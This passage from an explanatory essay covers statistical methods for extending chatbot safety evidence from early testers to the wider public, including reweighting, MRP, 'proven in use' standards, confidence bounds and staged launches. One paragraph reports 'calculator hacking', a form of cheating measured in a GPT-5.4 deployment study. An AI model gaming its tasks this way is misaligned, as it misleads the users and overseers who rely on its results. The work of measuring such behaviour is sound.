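The corrected estimate is right on average, but it depends almost entirely on two harms to high-risk testers, each of which adds 2 per 100,000. In about one test in seven, no high-risk tester would come to harm, and the corrected rate would be 0.96 per 100,000, slightly lower than the uncorrected one. For a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the interval for the overall rate runs from roughly 1 to 15 per 100,000.

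A common summary of how much precision weighting costs would hide this. Survey statisticians often report an effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly drawn people who would give an equally precise answer:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the chatbot, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 580,000, which suggests an interval from about 3 to 7 per 100,000. That interval is too narrow because the formula uses only the weights and assumes that results vary no more among heavily weighted people than among anyone else. Here, nearly all the variation is among the heavily weighted people. When precision is calculated from the harm rates themselves, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 61,000.

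Reweighting is still worth doing, because adding testers then reduces the error that remains. Before the correction, the million testers gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 35,000 users would, and ten million testers would have given about the same accuracy. After the correction, ten million testers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 610,000.

### Weights from the chance of joining

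Strata become awkward when a developer wants to adjust for age, language, country and experience together, because many combinations will contain hardly anyone. Inverse-probability weighting avoids the need to fill every combination. The developer:

1. combines data on the traits of its early testers and of a sample from the target population;
2. fits a model that predicts each person's probability of being in the early cohort from those traits;
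3. weights each tester by one divided by that probability;
4. divides the weighted number of harms by the sum of the weights.

If the chatbot eventually has 100 million users, one in 2,000 high-risk users and one in 96 low-risk users will have been early testers. The weights are then 2,000 and 96, which are in the same ratio as 20 and 0.96, so the answer is the same.

This version assumes that the early testers belong to the target population. They don't if, for example, a company tests in India and launches in America. For such cases, *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) gives each tester a weight of (1 − p) / p, where p is the estimated probability that a person with that tester's traits comes from the early cohort. The model that estimates p can't include country, because all the testers are in India and the whole target population is in America.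 As a result, the weighting can't remove effects specific to being in India from the estimate.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used reweighting in favourable conditions to estimate how many skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, had security vulnerabilities. The researchers deliberately drew 40% of their sample from skills that came with scripts, although these made up only 11.5% of the 31,132 skills in the full collection. The raw vulnerability rate was 38.7%. Weighting the sample to match the full collection reduced it to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% found by an automated scan of the whole collection. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had chosen the sampling rates themselves, whereas a developer relying on volunteers has to estimate them.

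Very large weights make an estimate unstable, so analysts sometimes cap them. Degtiar and Rose warn that capping introduces bias by changing the population the estimate describes. If the chatbot's developer capped the weights at 5, the corrected rate would vary much less from test to test, but it would average about 2 per 100,000.

### An election poll on the Xbox

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses a statistical model to predict the rate in each small group instead of relying on the few people observed there. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) applied MRP to a survey run on the Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. The survey collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made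 up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, although he lost the election.

Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 cells, one for every combination of sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. That left about two respondents per cell on average, far too few to measure each one separately. They fitted a regression that builds up each cell's prediction from its traits:

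log-odds of supporting Obama = baseline + state effect + age effect + sex effect + …

(They first used a similar regression to predict who would support either major candidate.) The model is multilevel because it treats the effects for, say, the 51 states (counting Washington, DC) as draws from a common distribution. If a state has few respondents, the model pulls its effect towards the average. The last step is ordinary post-stratification:

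estimate = sum over cells of (voters in cell × predicted support in cell) / total voters

They took the number of voters in each cell from 2008 exit polls, so in principle they could have made the same estimate during the campaign.

On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. The Xbox sample had very few women aged 65 and over, but the estimate for them, 49.5%, was still one point from the exit poll. The estimates for some larger groups were less accurate, including white moderates, for whom the gap was 7 points.

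This is impressive, but the problem suited the method. About half of voters support each candidate, so a few hundred answers carry a lot of information. Party and past vote also predict a person's next vote very well, and the poll asked about both. A chatbot developer has no equivalent question to predict which users will be harmed.

For rare harms, pulling small groups' estimates towards the average could be dangerous. If two of 2,000 high-risk testers come to harm, the model may attribute part of the excess to chance and lower the group's estimated rate. The model can also miss a danger that arises only from a combination of traits. If English-speaking teenagers and Hindi-speaking adults are both safe, a model that only adds the effects of age and language will predict that Hindi-speaking teenagers are safe too. Petrova and colleagues used an additive model like this to adjust their chatbot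 rankings to census figures for age, ethnicity and politics.

Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, developed a way to check for such gaps. MRP doesn't normally show how much each respondent counts, so they calculated approximate weights from the fitted model. They applied this to a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% of whom had kept their surnames. MRP lowered the national estimate to 29%. Raking, an older method that adjusts weights until a sample matches the population on each trait separately, lowered it to 26%. Raking was about 30% noisier, and some of its weights exceeded 30. But it corrected a substantial imbalance in one combination of education and decade of marriage that the MRP weights left in place, even though neither method explicitly adjusted for that combination.

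### When weights fail

Medical researchers use the same methods to apply a trial's results to patients who weren't in it. Degtiar and Rose set out the conditions under which this works, drawing on work by Elizabeth Stuart and colleagues and by Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl.

One requirement is overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of being in the early cohort. A preview restricted to adults has no 15-year-olds to weight up. Post-stratification makes the problem obvious, because the developer would have to divide by zero. MRP will still produce a number for 15-year-olds if the developer treats them as similar to 18-year-olds, and the output may not show that this number is a guess. Waymo's dynamic benchmark has the same gap for roads its cars have never driven on.

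Reweighting also works only if early testers come to harm as often as other people with the same measured traits. This condition fails if some unmeasured trait affects both who joins and who gets hurt. Suppose high-risk testers who signed up with a work email address come to harm half as often as other high-risk users, because they are more likely to have colleagues who notice when they are struggling. The developer would measure 50 harms per 100,000 in that group and report a corrected overall rate of 2.96 per 100,000 instead of 4.96. The surveys that overstated vaccination failed in much the same way.

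A drug trial estimates the difference a drug makes, so a trait that adds the same risk with and without the drug cancels out and doesn't need to be measured. A developer estimating the harm rate itself has to measure such traits too, because they affect the rate.

Finally, the product and the way people use it must stay the same, because reweighting can't correct for a new voice mode or for users who start copying dangerous tricks from one another. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) stresses that these methods deal only with differences between people in a trial and those outside it, and assume that the setting, treatment and outcome don't change.

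General measures of similarity can't confirm that the conditions hold. Degtiar and Rose describe an index by the statistician Elizabeth Tipton that compares two populations after grouping people by their estimated chance of selection:

similarity = sum over groups of √(target share × early share)

A score above 0.9 on the index means that results should generalise well, and a score below 0.5 means that they will be very hard to generalise. The chatbot's early cohort scores 0.99, although its harm rate is a quarter of the public's. A cohort with no high-risk users would still score 0.98. The index measures how many people are missing from the cohort, so it stays high here even though the few who are missing suffer most of the harm.

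A more useful check compares people who receive the same thing. Steventon, Grieve and Bardsley (2015), in *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, studied a British telehealth trial of 3,230 adults with chronic conditions. They compared the trial's control group, who received usual care, with patients outside the trial who also received usual care and were matched to the control group on 65 traits from their medical records. If those traits had captured everything relevant, the two groups should have fared about equally well.

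Before testing a new version, a developer with an existing chatbot could compare how often prospective testers and matched members of the public come to harm while both still use the old version. If the testers came to harm less often, some hidden trait would be distorting the comparison, and the gap would give the developer an idea of how much. For very rare harms, the developer would have to compare something more common, such as how often people act on a wrong answer.

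The adjustment has to be repeated, because the mix of participants can change from day to day. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation and found that much of the apparent movement in the 2012 polls came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that campaign events had more effect on who answered than on how people intended to vote. A frightening news story about a chatbot could similarly drive away its most anxious testers, and the harm rate would fall even though the product hadn't improved.

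### Bounds and hidden traits

If a stratum is missing altogether, a developer can still work out how much it could matter:

overall rate = (1 − missing share) × measured rate + missing share × unknown rate

Suppose the early cohort had no high-risk users, who make up 4% of the public, and the developer measured 1 harm per 100,000 users. With no assumptions about the missing 4%, the public rate could be from about 1 per 100,000, if none of them came to harm, to about 4,000, if all of them did. That range is too wide to be useful. If evidence from an earlier chatbot suggested that high-risk users suffer between 10 and 200 harms per 100,000, the range would narrow to about 1.4 to 9 per 100,000.

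Another approach is to work backwards from a limit. If the developer had decided to accept no more than 3 serious harms per 100,000, the rate among high-risk users could be at most (3 − 0.96) / 0.04 = 51 per 100,000. Clinicians may find it easier to judge whether the rate is likely to be within that limit than to estimate it from scratch.

A developer can use sensitivity analysis in a similar way to account for a hidden trait. The developer supposes that high-risk members of the public are harmed more or less often than the high-risk people it tested, then recalculates. The table uses the test in which two of 2,000 high-risk testers were harmed and treats the harm rate among low-risk people as known.

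| Harm rate of high-risk public compared with high-risk testers | Corrected overall rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.0 | 1 to 8 |
| The same | 5.0 | 1 to 15 |
| Twice | 9.0 | 2 to 30 |
| Five times | 21.0 | 3 to 73 |

If the limit were 20 per 100,000, the hidden trait would have to multiply the risk by nearly five for the developer's best estimate to exceed it. But at the upper end of the interval, a factor of 1.3 would be enough.

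The choice of factor is a judgement, but known traits can inform it. For example, the developer can leave age out of its weights and see how far the estimate moves. If leaving out age halves the estimate, the weights may well be missing another trait with a similar effect.

### Results from chatbot data

Researchers have recently tried reweighting the opinions used to train chatbots. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) weighted 1,394 people from the international PRISM study to resemble American adults on seven traits. They trained one version of a Llama model on the weighted preferences and another on the unweighted ones. An AI judge compared the models' answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted version won only 52.0% of the comparisons.

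A version trained only on a panel of 145 people, chosen from the same pool to match American quotas, beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time. This result seems to favor choosing the right people over reweighting the wrong ones, but luck may explain part of the gap. Sana and colleagues proved that the two training objectives are identical on average over many possible panels, and they drew only one. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's American sample.

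Reweighting can work less well for rare labels. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population split evenly between people who readily see tweets as offensive and people who don't. They made the less sensitive group two thirds of the annotators, then restored the balance by duplicating the other group's labels. For offensive language, the model trained on the rebalanced labels gave probabilities about as accurate as those of a model trained on labels from representative annotators. For hate speech, rebalancing brought no clear improvement, which they attribute partly to the label's rarity. Annotators had still applied that label 16.7% of the time, thousands of times as often as the chatbot in the example causes serious harm.

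A developer can also reweight prompts instead of people. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) proposes predicting a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one by giving more weight to old prompts that resemble the new ones. Doing the same for a launch would require early prompts that resemble the public's. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM*, compared groups of users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity scale where random samples scored 0.96, groups that differed in when they started or how heavily they used the chatbot averaged 0.61. Groups from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged only 0.05, even though the study used only English prompts.

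Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. These models lost about 88% of comparisons with models trained on the second group's own prompts. Prompts from different time periods were slightly less similar than prompts from different user groups, but models trained on one period and tested on another lost only 44% of comparisons. Matching prompts on a general similarity score would therefore not reliably ensure that performance carries over.

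OpenAI has tried to avoid the early cohort altogether. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model rewrite the last reply without seeing the original. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The study covered four releases and used about 1.3 million conversations. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast had the correct direction 84% of the time.

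For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error from changes in the conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

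That is encouraging for a company replacing one public chatbot with another, because most of the new chatbot's future users already use the old one. It helps less with a new product, which has no conversations to replay. The method also counts bad replies rather than the people harmed by them, and it can't show how someone would have responded to the new model over several weeks.

### Data the developer may not have

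To reweight early users, a developer needs to know the relevant traits of both those users and the population it expects next. Four traits would be useful for most chatbots.

| Trait | What the developer usually has | What better data would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A birth date typed at sign-up, or an estimate from activity | Identity checks, or closer analysis of what people write |
| Language | The language of messages and device settings | Asking which language people would prefer, since some use English only because it works better |
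| Purpose | Little until people start chatting | Classifying private conversations |
| Prior experience | How long someone has used the developer's own products | Questions at sign-up, or data from other companies |

Information about the target population can be even harder to get, and choosing the wrong target can distort results more than using a crude weighting method. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 Americans who used AI assistants. No census of these users exists, so Zou estimated their ages and education by combining census data with published rates of AI use. With these weights, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, close to the unweighted 60%. Weighting the same people to resemble all American adults moved the figure to 52% and cut the effective sample size to about 620. A developer that weights its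 testers to match the census would make the same mistake, unless it expects its later users to resemble the general population.

Weighting can barely change an estimate even when the sample is unrepresentative. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, weighting by gender, age and region moved the share of people using AI chatbots from 80.4% to 80.1%. The sample may have been close to the population, or respondents may have differed from it in ways that gender, age and region don't reflect.

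Collecting more traits reduces users' privacy. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations. When choosing between hypothetical subscriptions, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their chats at $11.20 a month, rising to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. But purpose, the trait most closely connected with many harms, is hard to establish unless a person or a program reads what people wrote.

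Respecting people's privacy also makes the remaining data less representative. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded temporary chats, as those users would expect. But Zou found that people with more sensitive tasks tended to use more protective tools, such as temporary chats and history deletion. A developer's logs therefore probably underrepresent the conversations in which a bad reply could do the most damage.

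Post-stratification doesn't require names or transcripts, because it needs only the number of users and harms in each stratum. A developer could ask users about their purpose and experience in broad categories, then discard the individual answers once it had the totals. This protects privacy less as the strata get smaller, since a count of one harmed Burmese-speaking 13-year-old may be enough for somebody to recognise her.

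## Using early evidence in a safety argument

Better recruitment and reweighting improve the evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether it justifies the next stage. "It was safe for the first users, so it will be safe for everyone" gives a reviewer nothing to check. A checkable claim names:

1. the early cohort, what it used and for how long, and how many harms the developer would have heard about;
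2. the target population;
3. the strata that differ between the two;
4. the harm each stratum could suffer, and the highest rate the developer will accept;
5. the evidence that covers each difference, or the assumption that takes its place.

Engineers who build telephone exchanges and reactor controls have worked with similar rules for decades.

### Reliable for whom?

A program's failure rate depends on what people do with it. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed testing a program according to its operational profile, which lists everything users do with it and how often they do it. In a later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa describes a call-forwarding service for which 85 of the 500 test cases (17%) were fax calls, to match their share of use. A good result would hold for customers who send faxes about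 that often, but an office that sends little else could see far more failures, or far fewer.

Musa assigned extra tests to critical operations and thought a rough usage profile was much better than none. He also noted that companies usually estimate how people will use a product before approving it, because they need to show that it will make money. A chatbot company that has forecast revenue from teenagers therefore cannot credibly claim that it did not expect them to use the product.

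Beta tests can have the same problem. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs paper, found that a large system's reliability in its beta test differed from the forecast and attributed the difference to a different operational profile.

### "Proven in use"

Safety standards sometimes let a manufacturer rely on a component's past record, under strict conditions. For reused software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) requires that the combinations of inputs expected in the new use occurred in the old one "with the same relative frequency". Even then, it allows a "proven in use" claim only for the lower two of its four safety levels.

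*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses a hypothetical temperature sensor to show why operating conditions matter. A hundred of these sensors have run for just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, they should fail less than once in about 167,000 hours, which meets the lowest safety level's limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. The supplier then sells the sensor to a plant that regularly reaches temperatures the old plants reached only in emergencies. The old plants shut down after each emergency, which restarted the software, but the new plant keeps running, so errors build up until they overflow the sensor's memory. The sensor then fails about once every two weeks.

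New supporting chips contributed to the failures, so both the system and its use had changed. The fault was also in the part of the software that kept the error log, so Ladkin adds the condition that the supplier must be certain to detect every failure.

Nuclear regulators are equally strict. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts past operation as evidence only if the software's functions and inputs are "demonstrably the same" in the new installation. The task force treats the operating record as a kind of test result, not as proof of good design, and says its positions also apply to artificial intelligence in nuclear plants.

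No chatbot could meet these conditions when it opens to the public, because the mix of conversations is bound to change. But discarding the entire early record would be wasteful, and we can calculate how much of it still counts as evidence.

### Discounting an old record

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Engineers test such a system on several kinds of incident, and it passes every test. If the mix of incidents then changes, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate becomes approximately

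upper limit = 3 × largest value of (new share of incidents ÷ number of tests of that kind)

If the shares have not changed, this limit is the rule of three. Otherwise, it depends on the kind of incident the engineers tested least relative to its new share, because a record without incidents is the weakest evidence for that kind.

In one example, only six of 3,000 tests covered a rare kind of incident. If its share rose from 0.2% to 10.2%, the upper limit would be 51 times as high, or about 40 times by an exact calculation. If 300 tests of that kind had been added beforehand (10% more tests), the upper limit would have little more than doubled in the worst case.

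The amount of future use matters as well as the mix. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much confidence a clean record justifies when a system's use stays the same. If engineers were 90% confident beforehand that the system had no dangerous faults, then after a period without mishaps they can be 94% confident that it will run for five times as long again without one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests certifying new aircraft on this principle. The initial evidence would need to cover only a small fleet's first six months, and safe operation in those months would then support a larger fleet for the next six.

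Chatbot use can grow much faster than a fleet of aircraft. On this calculation, 50,000 user-months without serious harm would support another 250,000, which 100 million users would accumulate in under two hours. The calculation also assumes 90% confidence that the chatbot can never cause serious harm, which is very optimistic. With 10% confidence, the same record would support only another 2,000 user-months.

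### A subscriber chatbot opens to everyone

Suppose 200,000 adult subscribers have used a chatbot for three months, and the developer knows of no serious harm among them. The developer wants to open the chatbot to everyone aged 13 and over, and will accept at most 5 serious harms per 100,000 user-months. With 600,000 user-months of use, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5 per 100,000, which seems to leave a tenfold margin.

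The developer then divides the public into four groups that don't overlap. It estimates that it would have heard about a quarter of serious harms to subscribers in a mental health crisis and half of those to other subscribers. Multiplying each group's user-months by these reporting rates gives the amount of use that it effectively observed. (All the figures are invented.)

| Group | Share of public | Effectively observed user-months | Highest overall harm rate the record allows, per 100,000 | Observed user-months needed |
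|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 10% | 0 | No useful limit | 6,000 |
| Adults in a mental health crisis | 2% | 300 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Other adults who write in a language the chatbot handles poorly | 8% | 3,000 | 8 | 4,800 |
| All other adults | 80% | 296,400 | 0.8 | 48,000 |

The fourth column applies Bishop and Povyakalo's formula to each row. For adults in crisis, the limit is 3 × 0.02 / 300, or 20 per 100,000. There is enough evidence for the largest group but not for the other three. Three more months with the same subscribers would double the evidence, but the limit for adults in crisis would only fall to 10 per 100,000, and there would still be no data to calculate one for teenagers. Closely observing 8,700 user-months in the right groups would provide enough evidence for all three, provided nobody came to serious harm.

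A launch can also meet an overall limit while a small group suffers a high rate of harm. If only adults in crisis were harmed, one in 400 of them could suffer serious harm every month and the public rate would still be within 5 per 100,000. The developer should therefore set a limit for each group, which may require more evidence than the table indicates.

After supervised studies of the three neglected groups, the developer could write:

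> Version 4 will cause at most 5 serious harms per 100,000 user-months among users aged 13 and over. Adult subscribers used it for 600,000 user-months with no known serious harm. Supervised studies covered 6,000 user-months among teenagers, 900 among adults in crisis and 1,800 among speakers of poorly served languages, also with no serious harm. We assume that these groups will be 10%, 2% and 8% of users, that our reporting rates are right, that people will use version 4 at home as they did in the studies, and that any harms would appear within the length of the studies. We will stop admitting any group that exceeds its limit.

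A critic can now challenge the argument's assumptions, and would probably start with the one about behaviour at home, since people may hold back in a supervised study.

### Should the safest people go first?

The best reason to start with resilient, well-supported users is that some faults would affect anybody. If a chatbot shows users one another's conversations, a few hundred employees can discover this as well as a few hundred teenagers could, and with less harm. The early stage also lets the developer check that its reporting button works before relying on it.

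Medicine has long tested drugs in stages. Many drugs go first to a few dozen healthy volunteers, mainly to find out what dose people can tolerate. Later trials test whether the drug helps patients, and then whether it does so safely in a larger and more varied group. Good results in healthy volunteers justify the next trial, but not sale to the public. A developer, by contrast, can release a chatbot to everyone right after testing it on a similarly unrepresentative early group.

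The case against launching to the safest group first concerns how well evidence from that group applies to later ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a driverless car's clean record in winter should count in summer. In its example, engineers are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions fall from 14% to 9% of driving situations. Even then, 1,000 clean winter situations count as only about 120 clean summer ones, and additional winter driving adds progressively less.

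A developer that chooses to start with its safest users expects the next stage to be more dangerous, so it can't argue that the next stage will be at least as safe as the current one. That argument would suit a launch whose early cohort was riskier than the public, as My AI's may have been if it included a larger share of teenagers.

A safest-first launch also tends to bring in the people at greatest risk all at once, in the largest stage. In the chatbot example from earlier sections, about 4,000 high-risk users would suffer serious harm in the first month of a release to 100 million people. An intermediate stage with 3,000 high-risk users would probably reveal the danger, with about three of them seriously harmed. Starting with the safest group is therefore reasonable if the developer claims little from that group's results and adds a small, closely watched stage for the others. That stage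 must include the people most at risk, whom the spironolactone trial excluded.

### A regulator that chooses the size of the test

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) presents an economic model in which a regulator can require beta testing. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release an AI system to everyone or must limit it to a test of a certain size. After seeing any results, the regulator approves the system or orders its withdrawal.

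A larger test is more likely to reveal something useful:

chance of learning = (testers ÷ κ)^α

Here κ is the number of testers that guarantees a result, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly smaller tests become informative. If α is 0.5, a quarter of κ gives a 50% chance. Each tester also adds to the expected harm, so when the system is too uncertain to release immediately, the best size is

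testers = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the population size, and Λ is the ratio of the expected benefit of acting on the test results to the expected net cost of admitting one more tester. If α is 0.5, doubling Λ quadruples the size of the test, up to the maximum.

Without regulation, the developer tests on too many people because it ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic than the public. A tax on the expected harm could correct this if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, but the developer has a reason to hide its optimism. Limiting the size of the test avoids this problem.

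In a 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that a test perfectly reveals the harm to others, and they favoured mandatory testing combined with liability. The 2025 version more realistically allows some uncertainty to remain after the test, and they kept its two-step policy in 2026.

All the households in the model are identical, so any group of testers is a fair sample. Early harm can differ from long-run harm, but these errors average out to zero. Real early cohorts break this assumption. If the regulator's limit were 3 serious harms per 100,000 user-months, the cohort recruited through work email addresses would have a rate of 1.2, and the regulator would approve a chatbot that goes on to cause 4.96.

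In the model, a regulator that learned nothing from the test would withdraw a system this uncertain. A misleading test can therefore do more damage than an uninformative one, and adding testers makes a misleading result more likely. A developer that wants approval also has an incentive to choose the users least likely to expose problems, so the regulator would need to decide who takes part as well as how many. But admitting more vulnerable people would raise the expected harm per tester, which makes the best test smaller if nothing else changes.

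### Tracking harm by sign-up date

Some assumptions can be checked only after release. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that launching a driverless car despite uncertainty about its safety may be tolerable if feedback will reliably and quickly reduce that uncertainty. For a chatbot, useful feedback means harm rates for each stratum, broken down by when people signed up.

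| Pattern | Assumption that has probably failed |
|---|---|
| New users come to harm more often in their first month than earlier users did in theirs, on the same version | Later users resemble earlier ones in the same stratum |
| Harm rises the longer people in each sign-up group use the chatbot | People keep using it in the same way |
| Harm jumps in every sign-up group in the same week | The system and its surroundings have stayed the same |
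| A vulnerable stratum is much larger than expected, though its harm rate is unchanged | The forecast of who would join was right |

An overall rate would combine these. Even separate rates can be ambiguous, because the sign-up date plus the time since sign-up always equals today's date. If harm rises steadily in every group, the rates alone can't show whether the cause is longer use or a gradually worsening product. Keeping a random group of users on the old version can help distinguish the two.

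The developer also has to decide in advance what would make it stop. The written claim allows at most 50 serious harms per 100,000 user-months among teenagers, since they are 10% of users and the overall limit is 5 per 100,000. Suppose the developer admits 4,000 teenagers in the first month and hears about half of all harms. If the claim is true, the developer should expect at most one report, and the chance of four or more is under 2%. Four reports would therefore be a good reason to stop admitting teenagers. If the real rate were five times the limit, the developer would have a 73% chance of receiving at least four reports within the month.

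The rule works only if the reports reach someone who will act on them, which did not happen with Sydney. The developer must also know which users are teenagers.

### What developers disclose about their early users

Published safety documents rarely provide enough information to fill in the subscriber chatbot's table. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie safeguards mainly to a model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can follow that approach without comparing its early users with later ones. The EU's code of practice mentions giving vetted users access first to limit risk, but it doesn't treat those users as a sample to describe.

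OpenAI's count of nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5 does not show how many people used the model, for how long or for what. Anthropic gave somewhat more information when it expanded Project Glasswing, naming industries that its first partners had not represented well. When OpenAI's researchers replayed old chats to test new models, they also stated whose conversations they had left out.

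The ICO's figures for My AI are one of the clearest published breakdowns of an early cohort by age, but they appeared more than a year after the launch. A system card could give similar information in a few rows showing each group's share of early use, its expected share after release and the number of harms found, without naming any customers.
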